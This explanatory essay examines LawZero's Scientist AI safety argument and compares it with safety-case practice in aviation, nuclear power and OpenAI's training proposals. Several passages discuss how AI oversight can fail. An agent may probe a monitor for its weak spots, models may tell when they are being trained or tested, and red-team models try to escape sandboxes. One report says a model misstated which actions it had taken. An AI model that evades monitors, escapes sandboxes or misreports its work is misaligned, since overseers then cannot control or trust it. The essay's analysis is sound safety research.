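A single pass through the network may give a poor answer to a hard question. A second trained component, the Explainer, therefore suggests statements that bear on the question, and the predictor judges them. Asked whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, the Explainer might suggest "The drug blocks a certain enzyme." If the predictor gives this a probability of 0.7, and gives the drug a 0.8 chance of working if it blocks the enzyme and 0.1 if it doesn't, the answer is

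0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

The system averages over several sets of suggestions and can show them to the user as an explanation.

Fornasiere and colleagues call this component the generator and argue that it doesn't have to be neutral as long as the predictor judges its suggestions neutrally. That would be right for a perfectly consistent predictor, because the laws of probability would lead it to 0.59 whatever the generator suggested. A real network isn't perfectly consistent, so a biased generator could shift the answer by choosing suggestions that the predictor misjudges.

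During training, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever the data record that someone claimed X. Nearly all records outside mathematics and science are communication acts, so without this requirement the predictor would get little training in estimating whether claims are true.

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge recurs here because no record shows whether most of these claims are true. The network might therefore learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people say X", like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also appear in measurements, proofs, translations and contradictions, and that a single meaning for all of these explains the data more compactly than a special meaning for each. This is plausible for subjects with plenty of measurements, but if experts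 share a mistake that no measurement has exposed, both readings of "X is true" fit the data equally well.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives a broader reason for doubt, arguing that likelihood, which developers train language models to maximize, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It argues that what stays the same across contexts is a better guide. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they expect one fact to explain many records from different sources, but they still need evidence that training would find that fact.

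The predictor's designers describe their assumptions about meaning as "empirical adequacy premises" that nobody has proved, and they suggest tests. A tester could check whether the predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation, or whether it answers "X" differently from "Someone said X". The designers also accept that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, because a network may represent things that it can't put into words.

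### A posterior without favourites

The design includes a rule called *consequence invariance* to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, such as predicting a bank run and thereby causing it. Developers may not reward, update or select a predictor based on the effects its answers would have, even when they choose which saved version to keep. They may still train it to predict consequences. If they record what happened after a forecast, they may use that record only as ordinary data in a later training run.

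Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Their definition starts with a list of every possible history of the world, each with a prior probability. A *shuffle*, σ, pairs each history with another one (or with itself) that has the same past, without changing the prior probability of any event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling a question never changes the predictor's answer.

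For a small example, suppose the histories differ only in last year's weather and tomorrow's toss of a fair coin:

| Last year | Tomorrow's coin | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | Heads | 0.3 |
| Wet | Tails | 0.3 |
| Dry | Heads | 0.2 |
| Dry | Tails | 0.2 |

Swapping heads and tails is an allowed shuffle because it leaves last year's weather unchanged and exchanges each history with an equally probable one. If the data show that last year was wet, heads and tails each have a posterior probability of 0.3/0.6, or one half. The posterior probability is therefore the same for the question and its shuffled version.

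The general proof has four steps.

1. By the definition of conditional probability, the posterior's answer to a shuffled question is Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).
2. The data are about the past, and a shuffle doesn't change the past, so we can write σDₙ in place of Dₙ.
3. The top of the fraction is now the prior probability of a shuffled event, σ(y and x and Dₙ), and the bottom is that of σ(x and Dₙ).
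4. Shuffles don't change prior probabilities, so we can remove σ from both. This leaves P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ), which is Pₙ(y | x), the answer to the original question.

The proof is sound, but it only covers ways of shuffling futures that leave their prior probabilities unchanged. If wet years make rain tomorrow more likely, swapping rain and sunshine changes those probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover that swap. A useless predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also consequence-invariant.

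An example from Bengio and colleagues shows that consequence invariance prevents some steering but not all. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and if the published chance of "up" is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true chance. A predictor could forecast 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5. Each forecast would be accurate, and the number would drift towards 5. Swapping up and down also turns −2 into 2, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives "up" a chance of 3/4 at −2 must give it 1/4 at 2. The property rules out the predictor that steers towards 5, because it forecasts 3/4 at both. It doesn't rule out a predictor that steers towards 0, which forecasts 3/4 at −2 and 1/4 at 2.

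The theorem is about the posterior, but a half-trained network will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues ask only that the objective and the training process be invariant. They call even this a strong requirement, "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", though they think developers could design an objective that has the property by definition. Developers could also check the training code for any reward that depends on consequences. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a reward would violate the mathematical property, but they haven't shown that code without one always satisfies it.

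### A guardrail that relies on the predictor

A disinterested predictor has no reason to refuse a dangerous question. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a harmful event, H, which the designers define in advance, both if the user sees the answer and if the user doesn't. In this example, releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

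The rule compares log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The scaffold withholds an answer if

logit(risk if released) − logit(risk if withheld) ≥ α.

With risks of 30% and 1%, the difference is about 3.75, far above a cautious threshold such as 0.1.

Small increases in risk can still add up across many answers. The guardrail would release a hundred answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If these increases accumulated, they would multiply the odds by about 8,000, and a one-in-a-million risk would become nearly 1%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that, even with a perfect posterior behind the guardrail, the released answers would together stay within an overall limit, A_safe. They leave this for the deployer to establish.

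Another weakness is that the guardrail depends on the predictor it guards. If the predictor underestimated harm, the guardrail would let the predictor's own harmful answers through. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor.

### The bound and its short proof

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They measure the risk with the posterior because nobody knows the true probabilities. So if the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that helps people make it may not count as dangerous.

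They then sort predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

Here is an invented case with three bands and a C_bad of 10:

| Loss | Dangerous at initialization (per million) | Dangerous after training, at most (per million) | Chance that training ends here |
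|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 | 1% |
| Medium | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| Low | 2 | 20 | 90% |

The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.9 × 20, or 21.7 in a million. If we didn't know where training would end, we could assume the worst band, which gives a bound of 40 in a million. This bound is C_bad × R_shell, where C_bad is 10 and R_shell is 4 in a million.

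The general proof does the same with any number of bands:

chance of a dangerous predictor
= sum over bands of (chance of the band) × (dangerous share after training)
≤ sum over bands of (chance of the band) × C_bad × (dangerous share at initialization)
≤ C_bad × R_shell × (sum of the chances of all bands)
= C_bad × R_shell.

The last step works because the chances of all the bands add up to 1. The same algebra would work for any other property, such as being bad at chess questions. It doesn't use honesty, Bayes' rule or consequence invariance, which matter only as reasons to expect small values for R_shell and C_bad. Everything depends on those values:

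| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1, so no information |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁴ |

The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

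Their case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to a large group of users who were healthy at first. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

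0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so tiny because the calculation assumes independent mistakes, and neural networks' mistakes are seldom independent. A predictor might have learned that warm, supportive replies are harmless, and this one error could lead to all 10,000 wrong judgements. If 1% of the predictors in a band had learned it, the dangerous share would be at least 1%. Such a predictor would count as dangerous even without a harmful goal, because the definition of "dangerous" depends only on effects.

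To guard against errors like this, the design requires developers to devote a minimum share of training questions to harm. A predictor that misjudges supportive replies will then have a higher loss, and further training may correct the error. This doesn't necessarily reduce R_shell, because R_shell is the share in the worst band, even if training soon moves past that band.

An appendix to the paper therefore treats each band separately. It limits the chance that a trained predictor in a given band is dangerous to

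exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

dΨ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is among predictors with similar losses, and N is the number of such patterns. K_μ allows for initialization that happens to favour these patterns. K allows for accidental clues, such as the size of the weight updates, that could lead training towards dangerous predictors. With invented values of 100 for K, 50 for K_μ, 200 for ln N and 1,000 for dΨ, the limit is e^−650, which is practically zero. If dΨ were only 300, the formula would give e^50, which sets no limit. Bengio and colleagues warn that dΨ can fall sharply if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

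They also intend to start from random weights instead of an existing language model. If developers started from a language model to save money, they would have to estimate what share of the predictors made from that model would be dangerous, and arguments about random networks wouldn't be enough for that estimate.

### Does training favour them?

The case for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument works well against the worry that rewarding a system for approval will teach it to deceive people, because the design has no such rewards. It works less well for ordinary errors. Training tends to find rules that are easy for a network to learn, and "supportive replies are harmless" may be easier to learn than the truth. Training could then make this error more common within a band even though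 nobody rewarded harm.

A network trained for accuracy might also develop a hidden process with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to produce coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. This argument therefore depends on the same two numbers.

Bengio and colleagues propose ways to look for evidence against their assumptions. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow loss band. If they found many, R_shell would probably not be small. If they found none, they couldn't conclude that R_shell was small, because the search might have missed some. The right comparison group is also hard to get, because a random network will almost never have a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating how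 common rare states are. To test C_bad, researchers could check whether anything visible during training, such as gradients, predicts which predictors with similar losses will be dangerous.

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result. If training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. But real training stops at some point, and this result does not bound the risk at that point.

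### Which premises need evidence

Bengio and colleagues separate their theorems from their informal claims, and they label many of the premises "requirements". It is more useful here to sort the parts of the argument by what could support them:

| Part of the argument | Kind | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "Honest" means calibrated, fair and non-strategic | Definition | The authors' choice |
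| "Dangerous" means exceeding A_safe behind the guardrail | Definition | The authors' choice |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Theorem | The four-step proof |
| The risk is at most C_bad × R_shell | Theorem | The algebra, if C_bad exists |
| Confident errors become rare with enough training | Theorem | A proof that assumes convergence to the posterior |
| All training data are contextualized | Design requirement | Inspection of the data, once a method exists |
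| No reward depends on consequences | Design requirement | Inspection of the training code |
| "X is true" has its intended meaning | Empirical assumption | Tests with paraphrases and translations |
| Training approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Empirical assumption | Experiments |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Empirical assumption | Informal arguments, and searches that could refute them |
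| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Empirical assumption | A separate check for each use |

Bengio and colleagues require both that the predictor gets no rewards for consequences and that C_bad is small. Listing these together makes C_bad look more like a design choice than it is, because developers can decide to leave out the rewards but can't decide that C_bad will be small. Bengio and colleagues also require that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operate in the past. Developers can build this assumption into the predictor's models of the world, but whether it holds in the real world is again Hume's problem of induction.

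### LawZero's public claims

When LawZero announced the paper, it claimed that, under stated conditions, the chance of ending up with a dangerous system is "extremely small". No calculation supports this phrase. The theorem shows that the risk is small if two numbers are small, but the argument that they are small is informal.

The announcement also promises "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is partly true, because a predictor that gets closer to the posterior also estimates harm more accurately. But the guardrail withholds some answers, including accurate ones, so users give up some information for safety. Designers face another trade-off when they set A_safe. A stricter limit allows less harm, but more predictors count as dangerous, so R_shell may rise.

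*The Case for Scientist AI* goes further and concludes that "SAI [Scientist AI] training does not produce a schemer". That would require every training run to succeed, whereas the theorem only limits the probability of failure, though the post does mention that the assumptions need testing. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety", and that this takes only a different training objective and different processing of the data. Developers control both, but these choices don't settle what a trained network will do.

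LawZero says its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. Yet in its announcement, LawZero also calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring other companies' most advanced systems. Monitoring is harder than answering ordinary questions, because an AI agent that needs the predictor's approval to act may search for actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. A predictor with only a few weak spots could be safe for ordinary users and still fail against such an agent. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions outside the scope of their argument.

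### Criticism and evidence so far

Most outside criticism addresses the 2025 proposal. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, for example, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. In the 2026 design, the guardrail would check the answer before it is released. This helps if the designers' definition of harm covers such plans and the predictor detects the risk.

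The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because two things can go together for many reasons. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects, and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The poster answered that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. Both overlook that the predictor could learn from the many experiments people have already recorded. Where the records don't settle a question, Fornasiere and colleagues want the predictor to average over the competing theories and have no incentive to run an experiment. That is good for safety, but it supports the post's prediction that LawZero will fall behind companies whose systems explore for themselves. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search for information and use tools under rules that people can audit.

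The post's last objection is that training on human text brings back the human characters a model can play, including malicious ones. Contextualization is meant to prevent this, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) is more favourable. It recommends using the predictor's risk estimates as one layer of protection, alongside partly independent checks and controls. This would help if the predictor misjudged all supportive replies, as long as the other checks didn't share its mistake.

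There is little experimental evidence so far. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was building and evaluating the components step by step, and that ensuring the predictor accurately predicts what would happen if it gave a different answer was an open problem. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no experiment on the predictor, though the page may have been incomplete, since it also left out the safety paper. The one experiment it listed found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had switched off some of their activations or added noise to them. Since developers sometimes switch off activations during training, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell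 that it is in training.

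## Combining proofs and tests in one argument

Bengio and colleagues' argument combines theorems, rules for developers and assumptions that only experiments can check. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long had to combine the same kinds of support. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

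Some regulators tell engineers which steps to follow and which documents to produce. With a safety case, engineers are freer to choose their methods but must explain why the results show that the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to give such an explanation. It considers a system safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case doesn't have to show that nothing can go wrong.

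### A safety case for the library assistant

Suppose the librarians claim that their copying assistant misleads readers on fewer than one question in 500. A reader could get a false belief because the text on the screen is false, or because true text gives the wrong impression. The argument has to deal with both, and each of its premises needs its own support:

| Premise | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
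| Everything on the screen is a copied record | Proved | The proof about the copying code |
| The machine runs the code as the proof assumes | Tested | Trials of the installed machine |
| A librarian checks every record before adding it | Required of the builder | A written procedure and spot checks |
| Accurate records mislead readers on at most one question in 1,000 | Tested | 3,000 questions without a failure, by the rule of three |
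| Future questions will resemble the tested ones | Tested | Regular comparison with the questions readers ask |

The fourth premise accounts for half of the permitted failures, so the librarians have to show that false text misleads readers on fewer than one question in 1,000. That limit determines how strict the spot checks must be.

The labels also help people see what to recheck when something changes. If a programmer edits the copying code, someone has to redo the proof. If the library opens a medical section, the proof still holds, but readers will ask new kinds of questions, so the librarians need new tests. A premise labelled "required of the builder" is an instruction, so someone has to check that people follow it before the argument can rely on it.

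### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can contain a mistake, and the figure at the end of it usually doesn't allow for that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the system fails and A that the argument is sound. Then

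P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose engineers prove that a system has a failure chance of 10⁻⁹. There is a 1% chance that their argument is unsound, and in that case the system has a 10% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is

10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about a million times the proved figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so proving a figure of 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference. Even a proof that failure is impossible would leave the answer at one in a thousand. To get it down to two in a billion, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of an unsound argument from 1% to one in a hundred million.

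Correcting for doubts about an argument matters much less when the original failure chance is larger. If tests support a failure chance of one in 1,000, the same doubts raise it to about two in 1,000. So if people had equal doubts about both arguments, a system whose proved failure chance looks a million times lower than the tested one would be only about twice as safe.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to roughly estimate how often arguments are unsound. One estimate is that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some retractions are due to misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

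They also divide the doubt into three parts. An argument is sound if its background theory is adequate (T), its model of the particular situation is adequate (M), and its calculations are correct (C), so

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

For a verified program, the theory might be the mathematical account of the programming language. The model would include the specification and the description of the machine, and the calculation would be the proof. If we are 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.99% sure of the proof, P(A) is about 98.9%. Nearly all the doubt is about the model, so a better proof checker would hardly reduce it. This fits Fonseca and colleagues' finding that the bugs in verified systems were outside the proved protocols.

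One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general. But when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower than the estimate, and it could be much higher.

Another objection is that the problem seems hopeless, because any new argument could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument still helps. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. But independent arguments are hard to find. For example, a proof and a test that use the same bad definition of "mislead" are not independent, because the definition makes both unsound.

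### Software that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case where engineers can safely multiply two small probabilities. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so one could reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

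Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, never has a critical failure, however long it runs. They ignore failures caused by worn-out parts, which engineers can account for separately. Proofs, inspections and tests can't make anyone certain that a system is perfect, but they can support a probability that it is, such as 99%.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system isn't perfect. A perfect simple system would always shut down the reactor, so the reactor can stay on only if the complex system fails and the simple one has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most

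p_A × p_B.

If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, this is one in 100,000.

Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would be a mistake if both systems were complex, because they would tend to fail on the same hard demands. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The actual joint rate is one in 10,000, because both systems fail on a hundredth of the hard demands.

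With a possibly perfect system, hard demands don't cause this problem. The simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. If the complex system fails on a demand, we learn that the demand was probably hard, but not whether the simple system has a fault. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise restrict the simple product to cases where one system is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

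Proofs and tests can also be combined for a single program:

P(failure) = P(the program has a fault) × P(failure if it has a fault).

Verification can support a low probability that a program is faulty, and tests can put an upper limit on how often a faulty program would fail. If there is a 1% chance of a fault, and a faulty program would fail on one demand in 1,000, the overall chance of failure on a demand is one in 100,000. This calculation has to use the failure rate of faulty programs, not the average for all programs. Suppose a company makes a hundred programs, of which 99 are perfect and one fails on one demand in 1,000. The average failure rate is already one in 100,000, so multiplying it by 1% would count the perfect programs twice.

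### Mistakes that both safeguards share

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and evidence about one can affect what people should believe about the other. If the primary system at a power station fails a test, the assessors may wonder whether its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If the same misunderstanding could have affected the design of the secondary system, they should be less confident in that too.

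Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability, C, that the two systems share a mistake, and assume that if they do, both will fail. Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no shared mistake:

P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula for a case where an unsound argument means certain failure. If C is one in 100,000 and the other numbers are the same as before, the limit is about two in 100,000. Improving both systems until P_A and P_B were each one in 10,000 would reduce the product to one in a hundred million, but the overall limit would still be slightly above one in 100,000. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends against claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for such shared causes.

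An accident investigation shows how a shared mistake can defeat a backup. In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. That computer produced the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could signal a problem, but the warning computer didn't act on that signal unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to a mistaken idea of how to assess a computer's health, which had affected the requirements for both the control and warning computers.

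One recommendation is to have a monitor check the claims in the safety case, because a component's requirements may be wrong. For example, the monitor could check that each engine's tank has enough fuel.

The librarians could use this approach if they replaced their copying program with a language model and told it to quote records word for word. A short program could compare each answer with the database and blank the screen if it found no match. Suppose the model invents a quotation once in 1,000 answers, and the short program has a 1% chance of being faulty. An invented quotation would then reach a reader at most once in 100,000 answers, plus whatever the librarians allow for shared mistakes.

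The librarians couldn't do the same for misleading answers, because nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises them. They could train a second network to detect misleading answers, but it would almost certainly miss some. The two networks might also fail on the same questions, so the librarians would have to test them together to find out how often both fail.

### What aircraft makers still test

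In aviation, official guidance covers how far a proof can replace tests. DO-178C is the certification standard for software in commercial aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also say that since 1992, when the previous version of the standard came out, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements.

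Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft. It used to test each small piece of code separately. With proofs, an engineer first writes down what must be true before and after each piece runs, much as Dijkstra recommended. Once the code is written, a tool tries to prove that it meets these conditions. The proofs take less work overall than the tests did, mainly because they make the software easier to maintain.

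A proof can also establish things that tests can't. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), which describes a draft of the supplement, gives the example of requirements with "always" or "never" in them, such as that a program never enters a certain state.

But the draft still required tests of the finished program as the main way to verify it. One reason is that engineers usually prove things about source code, the text that programmers write, while the aircraft runs the compiler's translation. Engineers who want credit for a proof about the source code must also show that the property still holds after translation. Airbus engineers do this by analysing the compiled code.

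Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, how long they take to run, and how they behave on the real hardware. Its requirements for larger parts of the software are in ordinary language, so there is no formal statement to prove. Engineers also have to justify each modelling assumption in a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can report.

Tests can reveal that somebody forgot a requirement. Engineers base their tests on the requirements, then check which lines of code the tests have run. If some lines never ran, a requirement or a test may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary. A proof covers every case of a requirement, but it can't show that the list of requirements is complete. Under DO-333, engineers who use proofs therefore carry out other checks, such as whether the requirements specify an output for every input. People still have to review the code to find parts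 that can never run.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that using proofs on the finished program doesn't change the objectives the program has to meet, but does change how engineers must check the verification itself. To help companies apply the DO-333 supplement, NASA commissioned the worked examples in *DO-333 Case Studies*, which use three kinds of formal method on a flight guidance system.

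### How AI developers argue

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for how well it does on tasks. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable.

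The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover training but not the later use of a model. None of the measures in the summary is a mathematical proof. Several are requirements that an inspector could check without observing the model's behaviour:

- Developers should keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
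- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
- Developers should clean their training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks.

If the storage works as designed, the storage rule can guarantee by construction that an agent can't change an old record, whatever the agent has learned. But the agent could still have written something false in the record.

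Other measures depend on tests. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits that block further progress. It also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments models run in, and to use live monitoring that can pause a run before an agent does harm.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It said that it couldn't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relied heavily on sandboxes and other security. It runs frontier training without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also uses several layers of protection in case one fails.

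Layering safeguards is sensible, but Littlewood and Rushby's work suggests caution about multiplying their failure rates. A model clever enough to escape from a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor. An exception might be a simple mechanism that physically cuts off the network, if engineers can make a good case that it has no faults.

OpenAI's safety cases can't simply assume that a model is honest. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it, and the blogger thezvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Any argument that relied on the model's own account of its work would have had a false premise. thezvi thought OpenAI's proposal would be a great improvement if the company fully carried it out, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

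The argument for the Scientist AI relies on honesty. Its formal parts include the proof that the ideal probabilities are consequence-invariant and the bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor. Most of the other premises are requirements for the developers or assumptions that need to be tested in experiments. The argument isn't a complete safety case, because a safety case is about a stated use, and Bengio and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to show that the ideal predictor would be safe in that use.

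Ord and colleagues' formula shows how much the unproved premises matter. Suppose someone argued that the chance of a dangerous predictor was one in 10¹⁴ because the two numbers in the bound were so small. The argument could still be wrong, and nearly all of that doubt would be about the two numbers rather than the algebra. If there were a 1% chance that it was wrong, and a 10% chance of a dangerous predictor in that case, the overall chance would again be about one in a thousand.

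### Whether the numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, so a precise-looking formula could make a guess seem more scientific than it is. The 1% and the 10% are invented, and Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values will seldom be available. Littlewood and Rushby say that their numbers represent assessors' beliefs, and acknowledge that nobody had experience estimating the probability that software is imperfect, because the idea was new.

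*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities that come from experts' judgement. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned NASA about the danger, but they had no large statistical trials to base their estimates on. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Declining to estimate the probabilities doesn't avoid the decision, because doing nothing also has risks.

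Rough numbers can also be enough to answer some questions. In the example with a proved failure chance of 10⁻⁹, changing the 1% chance of an unsound argument to 0.1% or 10% would make the overall chance of failure one in 10,000 or one in 100. We still wouldn't know the real risk, but both results are far higher than one in a billion, so we would know not to rely on the proved figure.

It is much harder to use guesses to show that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator will accept a failure chance of at most one in 5,000. The system passes if the chance of an unsound argument is 0.1% and fails if it is 1%, and an expert may have no good reason to prefer one figure to the other. The developer would need evidence, such as how often similar arguments have turned out wrong. Aircraft engineers have some evidence from decades of flights with software certified under their standards. Littlewood and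 Rushby think this record can support very low estimates of the chance that suitable software has a fault.
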